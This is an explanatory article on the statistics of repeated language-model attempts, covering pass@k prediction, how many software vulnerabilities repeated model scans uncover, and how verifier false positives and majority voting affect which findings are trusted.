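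They tested the method on recorded data from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking benchmarks, with 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions were closer to the true values than those of the other methods they compared. In a simulation with 64 problems, an average of four attempts per problem was enough to predict pass@1,000 with a typical error of about a quarter of a percentage point. However, the simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a beta distribution, so the simulation was guaranteed to satisfy the method's main assumption.

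Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n, but in general not for larger k, even with an unlimited number of tasks. In the simplest example, one attempt per task cannot distinguish the two benchmarks that both score 50% on one try, although their pass@10 values are 99.9% and 50%.

More attempts per task would distinguish that pair, but not every pair. Suppose that success rates on one benchmark are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while on another half the tasks have a success rate of 0.211 and half have 0.789. With three attempts per task, both benchmarks are expected to have no successes on a quarter of the tasks, one on a quarter, two on a quarter and three on a quarter. After 20 attempts, however, an average of 4.8% of tasks remain unsolved on the first benchmark and only 0.4% on the second. A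 tester who makes only three attempts per task can't tell which of these figures to predict, even after adding a million tasks. Unlike estimating an average score, predicting pass@k at large k takes many attempts per task.

Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' published data to measure how wide this gap is in practice. They treated the success rates over 10,000 attempts as the true rates and worked out every value of pass@1,000 consistent with a smaller number of attempts per task. The table gives the results as the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

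| Benchmark and model | Actual | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the failure rate of the larger model on MATH was uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600, while 64 attempts gave narrow ranges in all four cases. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, and chance variation in the counts makes them wider with only 100 to 150 tasks. Within those limits, predicting results at 1,000 attempts from 64 looks feasible, though Singh and Singh chose the four cases as illustrations and do not claim that 64 attempts are enough in general.

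They then fitted a beta distribution to the expected counts from 64 attempts. On MATH and CodeContests, it predicted 6% to 43% more failures than their central estimate from the full data. On GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, but even the lowest plausible value was more than 85 times as high. A single task out of 127 caused this error. The model had solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while its success rate on every other task was above 20%. A smooth curve that fits 126 fairly easy tasks assigns almost no probability to a task that hard.

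Predicting 99.999% instead of 99.8% is close enough for a benchmark score, but the implied failure rates, 0.001% and 0.2%, differ by a factor of 200. That makes the prediction badly wrong for someone who needs to know how often a system will still fail after 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh did not test the uneven allocation of attempts that Kazdan and colleagues recommend, which would have concentrated attempts on the one hard task and might have reduced the error.

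### Tasks with no recorded success

A recorded success rate of zero may only mean the model had too few attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested models on arithmetic in different number bases. For one small model multiplying four-digit numbers in base 7, pass@1 was 0 and pass@32 was 26%. Since pass@k cannot exceed k times pass@1, the true pass@1 was probably at least 0.8%. On eight-digit multiplication, some models stopped improving after 8 to 16 attempts, while others were still improving at 32.

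Even 10,000 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. The larger Llama model failed that many times on each of 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. By the 3/n rule, its success rate on each of them could still be up to 0.03%, and at that rate it would have about a one in four chance of solving the problem in 1,000 new attempts. Singh and Singh show that the treatment of these problems affects the estimate of pass@1,000. The estimate is 28.7% if p is exactly zero for all 87, and about 32% with a standard statistical correction that adds half a success and half a failure to every problem's count.

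The choice matters more at larger k. Under a beta distribution every task has some chance of success, so pass@k eventually approaches 100%. Levi's formula includes an upper limit on pass@k, which allows for tasks that the model will never solve. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. With equal numbers of attempts on each problem, their method overestimated pass@1,000 because it could not separate impossible problems from very hard ones. Concentrating the attempts on unsolved problems brought the prediction down to the true value of 50% much faster.

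A success rate of exactly zero often comes from the test set-up, since plain sampling gives every text some probability. The limit on answer length may be too short for any solution, or the decoder may exclude a token that every solution contains. The answer key may also be wrong. In the GSM8K experiment, the larger Llama model solved every problem but one at least once in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the official answer to the remaining problem was incorrect.

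### When attempts are not independent

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts at a task are independent, with the same p each time. Separate random draws from a fixed model should satisfy this, and Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, provides some evidence that they do. Ali ran small models through benchmarks 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that were right or wrong together on the same passes, which would suggest that something had affected a whole pass. No such groups appeared in 12 experiments where every answer had its own random seed, but they did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. With a shared seed, the same random number can tilt several multiple-choice answers towards the letter B. The test could have missed an effect limited to a handful of questions.

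A shared seed of this kind does not change the success rate on any single question. Using the same seed for all k attempts at one question is a more serious mistake, because the attempts may then repeat one another.

Some researchers adjust for similarity between attempts by counting k attempts as a smaller number. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough formula for this number, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts. The formula is correct for the precision of an average score. For that purpose, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) calculates that four answers from some Qwen models to one prompt are worth only two or three answers to different prompts.

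The formula can underestimate pass@k, because results on a benchmark are correlated whenever some tasks are harder than others, even if the attempts at each task are independent. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1/3, so the formula counts ten attempts as 2.5 and gives a pass@10 of 82% instead of the true 91%. The formula never counts the attempts as more than three, so its estimate of pass@k cannot exceed 87.5%, although the true value approaches 100% as k grows.

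Attempts are not independent when a model sees its earlier attempts or feedback on them. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their predictions because each attempt can then have a different chance of success. Attempts are also not independent when conditions change over time. Suppose an agent needs a website that is down on half of all days. The agent succeeds on 20% of attempts when the site is up and on none when it is down, so p is 10% on average. Ten attempts on ten different days have about a 65% chance of including at least one success, but ten attempts on a single day have only about a 45% chance.

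## How many real software faults do repeated runs find?

When a model searches a program for security faults, nobody knows beforehand how many there are, and one run may report several or none. Testers who repeat such a search usually look at the union of runs, every distinct finding that at least one run reported. Each fault has its own one-try success rate, so the union grows much as pass@k does, quickly at first and then more slowly.

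### One hundred queries about the Linux kernel

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on a fault he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The fault was a use-after-free, meaning that the program could go on using memory after releasing it.

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and asked it to look for use-after-free faults, and to report nothing rather than something false. With no tools, o3 could only read the code. In 100 runs of this query, it found the real fault in 8, concluded in 66 that there was no fault, and produced 28 false reports. Heelan does not explain why these numbers add up to 102, but perhaps a couple of runs contained more than one report.

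Someone who sent the query once would have missed the fault 92% of the time, usually getting an answer that the code was clean. At an 8% detection rate, the formula for planning attempts gives 36 runs for a 95% chance of at least one hit. But with only 8 hits in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 19 to 84.

Comparisons between models are imprecise too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the fault in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan considered o3 two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much in about one in five such comparisons.

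Heelan then gave o3 the code for every command that ksmbd handles, about 12,000 lines, and ran another 100 queries, only one of which found the known fault. At a rate of 1%, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once. Because a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 50 to about 12,000.

In the output of the other runs, however, Heelan found a report of a fault he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. The smaller extract did not include that code, so the model could find this fault only when given more code, although the extra code made the known fault harder to find.

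The proposed repairs also differed between runs. Heelan realised that his own repair for the first fault was inadequate. Some of o3's reports contained the same mistake, and others explained why that repair would not be enough. A tester who stops at the first correct report may therefore miss a better repair in a later one.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a much larger search. It reports about a thousand runs of an agent on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The agent used Claude Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, and the runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old fault that would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The runs also produced several dozen other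 findings.

The run that found the 27-year-old fault cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A budget of $50 would have paid for two or three average runs, and three runs picked at random from the thousand would have included the successful one about 0.3% of the time. Charging the whole $20,000 to that one fault would also be misleading, because the same money paid for the other findings. The average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars.

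Across the thousand runs, Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to focus on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same fault hundreds of times. They had Claude rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting faults, and they began with the highest-rated files.

Giving a model a narrower assignment can raise its chance of finding a fault on each run, which repeating the same query does not do. Suppose an undirected run finds an obvious fault half the time and an obscure one 1% of the time. A hundred such runs will find the obvious fault about 50 times and still have a 37% chance of missing the obscure one. If pointing an agent at the right file raises its chance of finding the obscure fault to 20%, ten runs on that file will find it 89% of the time. Heelan's results fit this, since o3 found the known fault eight times as often when it had about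 a quarter of the code to read.

We can't estimate the model's success rate from the OpenBSD search because the agents had different assignments. One success in a thousand runs does not mean that p was 0.1%, since most agents were focusing on other files. If only one agent worked on the file with the 27-year-old fault, it succeeded on its first try, which is compatible with any p above about 5%. The same method found several faults in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, after several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000. Neither search shows how much a second pass over the same files would have added.

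### Ten identical scans of one library

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating an identical search. Their system turns the fixes for past vulnerabilities into rules, lists the places in a program where a rule might apply, and asks a language model whether each place is faulty. They ran it ten times with the same small model, GPT-5 mini, on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. Every scan gave the model the same 8,115 places in the same batches, so any differences between scans came from the model's judgements.

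The ten scans reported similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each, but the findings themselves varied. Together the scans reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one.

Findings that appear only once suggest that there are others still to come. Ecologists have the same problem when they try to estimate how many species live in a forest from a series of field trips. One of their methods, called Chao2, uses the number of species seen on exactly one trip (f₁) and on exactly two (f₂). With m trips, the estimated number of unseen species is

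((m − 1) / m) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Wu and colleagues applied this to their scans and estimated that the system could report about 302 findings in Pillow, 59 more than it had reported in ten scans.

| Scans | Distinct findings, on average | Share of the ten-scan union | Share of the estimated 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55.3% | 44% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% | 55% |
| 3 | 184 | 75.8% | 61% |
| 5 | 208 | 85.7% | 69% |
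| 10 | 243 | 100% | 80% |

On average, the second scan added 32 findings, the third added 18, and the tenth added five or six.

The model gave the same verdict in all ten scans for 93.1% of the places. The 509 places that it called faulty in one scan and safe in another were all in 153 of the 1,345 batches, and places in the same batch tended to change together. A single change of judgement can therefore add or remove several findings.

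Wu and colleagues did not test these reports by running Pillow, so they are unconfirmed. Of the 2,125 findings they tested from other projects, they rejected 1,099 and obtained evidence for 644 by running the code. Some of the growth in the Pillow union therefore probably comes from false reports. False reports may also recur less consistently than true ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), most reports that matched a reference list recurred in all five runs, while most of the others did not.

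### Repeated searches with confirmed faults

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on 150 files of a program that passes requests to language models. They counted a finding only if it passed an independent review and a test reproduced the problem, and they merged reports with the same cause. Together, the 48 runs found 265 security faults.

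An average run recovered between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 55% for a single scan of Pillow, which was measured against ten scans. If two runs find the same number of faults, each finds at least half of their combined total, even if they have no faults in common. Measured against two scans, a single scan of Pillow recovered 81%, which is within the range that Galea Curmi and Wilde found. Their models' figures would probably have fallen too with more runs.

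A model's consistency was also a poor predictor of how many faults it found. Gemma-4-31B, a small model, was the most consistent. Its second run found all 19 faults from its first and four more, but those 23 were less than a tenth of the 265. GLM-5.3 found 127 faults in one run and 115 in the other, with only 82 in common, but its two runs together found 160, more than any other model's.

In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap between runs. They searched the firmware of Caliptra, a security component that checks whether a data-centre chip is starting up with genuine software. Five runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash reported about nine findings each and 25 distinct issues in total. Only 3 issues appeared in every run, and 16 appeared in just one. An average run reported about 36% of the 25 issues, whereas an average scan of Pillow reported 64% of the issues found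 across five scans. By the Chao2 formula, the same system would report about 20 more issues if it ran often enough.

False reports do not seem to explain this variation. Caliptra's maintainers examined all 24 findings from the first three runs without knowing which system had produced them. After the researchers settled disagreements over six of them, all 24 counted as real. The number of distinct issues is less certain, because MacDonald and colleagues treated findings within ten lines of each other as the same issue.

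A model's score can stay the same across repeated runs even when what it finds changes. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four plugins for the website software WordPress, each with one known fault. They used five prompts and ran every combination three times, which gave 360 reports. Qwen 3.5 found the known fault in 35% of cases in each round, but its result was the same in all three rounds for only half of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. These figures imply that it found the fault at least once in 11 to 13 of the 20 combinations, or 55% to 65%.

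Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rates, at 55%, 70% and 65%. No model ever found the fault in one of the four plugins, so Claude could succeed in at most 15 of the 20 combinations. The published rates imply that it succeeded in all 15 at least once over the three rounds.

### How quickly the gains run out

In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), additional runs soon stopped helping. An agent tried to reproduce 100 known faults in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, for a total of 63 different faults. A third attempt at the remaining 37 reproduced one more, and further attempts reproduced none.

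The first two runs already hinted at this, since further runs can add little when most successes recur. Of the faults found, 45 appeared in both runs and only 18 in just one. From those counts, the Chao2 formula estimates that about two more faults remained to be found, and later runs found one.

A simpler calculation estimates the gain from the next run alone. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with the idea of treating software testing as a search for new species. It uses the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next test input will reveal something new. In its basic form, the estimate is f₁, the number of things seen exactly once so far, divided by the number of inputs. When each scan reports many findings, f₁ divided by the number of scans approximates the number of new findings in the next scan. This gives 55/10, or 5.5, for Pillow after ten scans and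 16/5, or about 3, for Caliptra after five. A tester can weigh that number against the cost of another scan and the work of checking its findings.

This method assumes that the next run will resemble the earlier ones. In a single long session, later results can differ from earlier ones because the agent can build on its earlier work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents a budget of three million output tokens for each of 12 Windows components. GPT-6 Sol found 22 new faults in the second million and 43 in the third, so the rate at which it found faults was still rising when the budget ran out. Grok 4.7 found only one new fault in its last million tokens and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two, although both kept submitting reports.

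### Another run or a different model?

For Pillow, repeating GPT-5 mini was about as good as switching to a larger model. Wu and colleagues ran six other models once each on the same 8,115 places. One GPT-5 mini scan included 78% of the findings from GPT-5.5, a larger and more expensive model. The overlap between two GPT-5 mini scans was about the same, at 79%. Ten GPT-5 mini scans included 97% to 99% of the findings from GPT-5.5 and two other OpenAI models.

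Repeating the small model was also cheaper. Five GPT-5 mini scans cost about $805 ($161 each) and gave 208 distinct findings on average, while one GPT-5.5 scan cost about $900 and gave 127. GPT-5.6 Luna, another inexpensive model, may have been the best value, with 125 findings for $71. These findings are unconfirmed, so the counts do not show which option found the most real faults per dollar.

A different model helped much more on Caliptra. Three runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash found 16 distinct issues, and two more runs raised the total to 25. Adding three Gemini 4 Argon runs to the first three instead would have raised it to at least 43. Argon runs cost about $31 each, compared with $180 for Flash, but they were somewhat less accurate. Maintainers confirmed 10 of the 12 Argon findings they sampled.

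Both models proposed similar numbers of possible faults at the start, but when each model later reviewed its own candidates, Flash rejected 71% and Argon 47%. Some of the issues that only Argon reported may therefore be ones that Flash proposed and then rejected, so Argon did not necessarily search better than Flash.

The results for Pillow and Caliptra probably differ because the models had more freedom on Caliptra. On Pillow, every model answered the same narrow question about the same list of places. The Caliptra agents chose which parts of each file to investigate and which related code to read, so two models could differ in more ways.

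Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They searched one version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, for 64 faults that its developers disclosed after that version. Their own system found 33 with GPT-5 mini. Running it with a second model, Kimi-K2.5, raised the total only to 35. Adding the results of three systems from other organisations, which search in different ways, raised it to 43.

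Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 combinations differed in both model and agent software, and they also complemented one another. The two GLM-5.3 runs found 60.4% of the 265 faults, and only other combinations found the remaining 105. Thirty-eight faults were each found by just one combination. This does not show that variety is better than repetition for the same money, because nobody ran GLM-5.3 another 46 times. Variety can be cheap, though. GPT-5.6 Luna found an average of 105.5 faults at about $12 a run, while GPT-5.5 found an average of 86.5 at about $108 a run, excluding the cost of confirming the faults.

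### Why a complete union can still miss faults

If a tester repeats a search until new runs add nothing, the combined results include nearly every fault that the model and prompt are likely to find in that software. The program may still contain faults that this set-up has almost no chance of finding. Similarly, *STADS* (2018) argues that finding no vulnerabilities in a long fuzzing campaign, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, does not show that there are none.

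Statistical estimates of how many faults were missed have the same limit. Applied to the two GLM-5.3 runs, the Chao2 formula predicts that the model would eventually find about 179 faults, but the full set of runs had already confirmed 265. The formula uses only data on the faults a model has found, so it cannot account for faults the model would never find.

The Pillow experiment shows how an earlier step can set this limit. The version that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, but only five were among the 8,115 places the model examined. For most of the others, the system had no suitable rule or its rules did not match the faulty code. Repetition raised the number reported from one in a typical scan to four across ten scans, but no number of scans could have found more than five.

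Models can also miss a fault in code they examine. Six models failed to find one WordPress fault in 90 attempts, whatever the prompt. Where they examined the relevant code, they wrongly concluded that an earlier step had already made the input safe. The fault also depended on an option that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip that code. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Windows. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown fault, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a fault there.

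Using many models reduces this problem but does not remove it. Galea Curmi and Wilde later confirmed 65 faults, including ordinary bugs as well as security faults, that were missing from the results of their 48 main runs. Some came from runs with different prompts or extra information about the code, and others from reports that a model had made and then withdrawn when it reviewed its own work. On wolfSSL, 21 of the 64 disclosed faults were missed by every system. Four of them were in assembly code and a header file that none of the systems could read.

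## How are true findings separated from false ones across many runs?

Repeating a search adds false findings to the combined results as well as true ones. Someone who kept every report from Heelan's first 100 runs would have the real fault mixed in with 28 false reports. The value of the extra runs therefore depends on the verifier, which is the program, second model or person that decides whether a finding is correct.

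Two rates describe a verifier. It accepts a true finding with probability t and a false one with probability f, its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted finding is true are

(odds before the check) × t / f

If one report in five is true, the odds that a given report is true are 1 to 4. If a verifier accepts 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, acceptance multiplies those odds by 9, so an accepted report is true 69% of the time. If the verifier accepts true and false reports at the same rate, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

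A high t therefore means little by itself. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) tested a system of four agents on 202 pieces of Python code, 100 with a known vulnerability and 102 in which developers had fixed one. The system flagged a piece of code if either its security agent or its correctness agent did. It flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable samples, slightly more than a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, but also 85.0% of the fixed ones. The ratio t/f was 0.97, so a flag was no evidence that the code was vulnerable.

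A stricter rule, which weighted the agents' votes, flagged 37.7% of the vulnerable samples and 35.3% of the fixed ones. It greatly reduced the number of warnings but barely improved their quality. Rajan found that the system often recognised a dangerous operation but overlooked the added line that made it safe. Some of the fixed samples may contain other, unrecorded faults, but probably not 85% of them.

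### What different verifiers let through

| Verifier | How a false finding can pass | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended one | Valid proofs that take too long to check |
| Crash detector | The test uses the code in a way the real program never does | Faults that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check |
| Unit tests | No test covers the case that fails | Correct programs, if a test is wrong |
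| Model judge | A wrong answer looks plausible | Correct but unusual answers |
| Human review | The reviewer misreads the code | Faults the reviewer does not understand |

Proof checkers and crash detectors come closest to f = 0. A proof checker tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. A crash detector monitors a running program and stops it when it uses memory illegally. Anthropic used one in its searches for memory faults. With either tool, thousands of bad attempts by a model waste only computing time.

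Unit tests are a weaker check because they try only some inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a HumanEval task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The false positive rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used a larger set of tests to find wrong HumanEval programs that the original tests had accepted. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. An accepted program from the stronger model can still be more likely to be correct. If a strong model is right on 85% of attempts and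 its false positive rate is 31%, about 95% of its accepted programs are correct. For a weak model that is right on 10% of attempts and has a false positive rate of 1.5%, the figure is 88%.

Model judges can be much more lenient. Iyengar analysed recorded verdicts from eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so a judge's acceptance less than doubles the odds that an answer is correct.

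### How false positives limit the number of attempts

Suppose a model keeps trying a task until the verifier accepts an answer or n attempts run out. On each attempt, the model gives a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability pt, and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts with probability (1 − p)f. Let s be the sum of these two probabilities. To end with a correct answer on attempt i, the verifier must reject the first i − 1 answers and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)ⁱ⁻¹ × pt. Adding this up over n attempts gives

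(pt / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the chance of ending with a correct answer approaches pt/s instead of 100%. This limit is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and further attempts cannot raise it. The table shows the effect for a task with p = 1% and a verifier that accepts every correct answer.

| False positive rate | Highest possible success rate | Attempts needed to get 95% of the way there |
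|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 272 |
| 1% | 50% | 150 |
| 10% | 9% | 26 |

If the model's success rate and the verifier's false positive rate are both 1%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. To make use of rare successes, a tester needs a verifier whose false positive rate is far below the model's success rate.

On one task with a fixed p, extra attempts never lower the success rate. Across many tasks they can do harm, if accepting a wrong answer has a cost, because the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Updating the odds after each rejection gives these probabilities:

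| Attempt, after the tests reject all earlier ones | Task is hard | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the tester should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the tester should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the tester should make none.

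Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs, with 200 attempts per HumanEval task. When they assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even with computing treated as free. When they assumed less harm, the best number varied a lot between models, and they could not explain why. They also point out that a weaker model sometimes cannot match a stronger one however many attempts it gets, for example if 80% of its accepted programs are correct and the stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first try.

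In mathematics, solutions are also less trustworthy when a model needed more attempts to produce them. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, then asked human experts to check a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% when the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two model judges also rejected more solutions as the number of attempts rose, but their rates were far lower, at most 24.4% in the last group.

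Later theory has refined this limit but not removed it. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of such methods on a given question depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts (t) against the share of wrong answers it accepts (f) as it becomes more lenient. A tester can often choose a point on this curve by changing the passing score, and the best point depends on the number of attempts.

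With a single attempt, the success rate is pt, so a strict verifier can only lower it. In Iyengar's tests, an agent solved 32.5% of its SWE-Bench-Verified tasks on one try. Discarding every solution that a model judge scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no second chance. With more attempts, rejecting a correct answer matters less and a low f matters more. Iyengar's method therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four. It chose these settings using a small set of tasks with known results, and on new tasks it came within 0.33 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

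### Accepting any report or requiring agreement

A tester without a good verifier may use agreement between runs instead, keeping only the findings that several runs report. This can discard exactly the faults that repetition is good at finding. Suppose each run finds a fault with probability 8%, as o3 did with the ksmbd fault. Five runs all miss it with probability 0.92⁵, or 66%, so accepting any report catches it 34% of the time. The probability that at least three of the five runs report it is

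10 × 0.08³ × 0.92² + 5 × 0.08⁴ × 0.92 + 0.08⁵ = 0.0045

or 0.45%. Under the majority rule, five runs are about 18 times less likely to catch the fault than a single run whose report the tester simply accepts.

| Chance that one run reports it | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | 5.4% | 0.45% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 50% | 3.1% |
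| 90% | 99.999% | 99.95% | 99.1% | 59% |

The table applies equally to false findings. A majority rule removes a false finding that appears in 8% of runs but keeps one that appears in 90%. The rule selects findings by how often they recur, so it helps only if true findings recur more often than false ones.

In Snyk VulnBench JS, true findings recurred across runs more often than false ones, at least by the study's own measure. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, and their reference was the 44 findings reported by Snyk Code, a conventional code analyser that the company sells. They scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times each with Snyk Code and with Claude models in five configurations, for 300 scans in total. Counting each configuration separately, the Claude models reported 158 distinct findings that matched the reference, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. Of the 161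 findings that did not match, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared just once.

If every unmatched finding were false, requiring all five runs to agree would keep 85% of true findings and 14% of false ones, which multiplies the odds that a finding is true by about six. Requiring three of five to agree would have kept at least 134 of the 158 matched findings and 57 of the 161 unmatched ones.

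The reference set comes from the vendor's own tool, Snyk Code, so a match shows agreement with that tool and not necessarily a real fault. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for naming the right type of vulnerability even if it pointed to the wrong line. Two of the unmatched findings show why recurrence is not proof. Both were reports of SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into ordinary input. In one application, all 25 model scans reported it in a function that only logs the text and returns an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another, all 25 scans reported a case that Snyk Code had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. These two could account for as many as 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs.

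The matched findings were also mostly easy for the models to find again, which favours a majority rule. By contrast, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* covers 50 known vulnerabilities selected because models find them in some runs and miss them in others. Even the strongest of 50 models would find only about 27 of these vulnerabilities in an average run. Requiring most runs to agree would discard many real findings on a set like this.

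### When agreement is evidence of truth

In an open-ended search, a run may fail to mention a fault because it never looked at the relevant lines, so the omission is only weak evidence against another run's report. When a question has one right answer, every run has to give an answer, and the most common one can be chosen by vote. The right answer can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but it loses if 40% of the runs make the same mistake. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a shared mistake often won the vote.

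Repeated runs can often agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a university course, who asked models the same questions 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. The participants wrote their own prompts, but in a repeat with one fixed prompt on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model and no more accurate. Both are older models.

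Newer reasoning models may not solve this problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so voting did not become less useful overall. Weighting each vote by the model's apparent confidence was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model.

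A tester can avoid some of these problems by accepting every report at first, then using fresh runs to check each one. A model that finds a fault in 8% of searches may recognise it much more often when it is pointed out. If each check confirms the fault 90% of the time, requiring three of five checks to agree keeps it 99.1% of the time. But the vote can also favour a false report that looks convincing. If each check accepts such a report 60% of the time, the vote accepts it 68% of the time.

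Iyengar found both outcomes in the judges' recorded verdicts. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random, increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio of correct to wrong acceptance rates, t/f, fell slightly, so the extra checks did not help separate correct answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased that of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the final success rate by 4.8 percentage points. The extra checks failed on MATH-500 because a wrong answer accepted by one judge was usually accepted by most of them.

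Asking the same judge repeatedly may help even less than asking different judges. *FUSE* (2026) notes that five verdicts from one strong judge typically work no better than one. But *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports gains from repeated checks, finer scores and separate judgements for each criterion. Testers can find out whether repeated checks help in their case by trying them on findings they already know to be true or false.

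### What review costs

If no automatic check is good enough, a person has to read the reports. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand, or about 25 minutes each. That time included working out why the false warnings were wrong.

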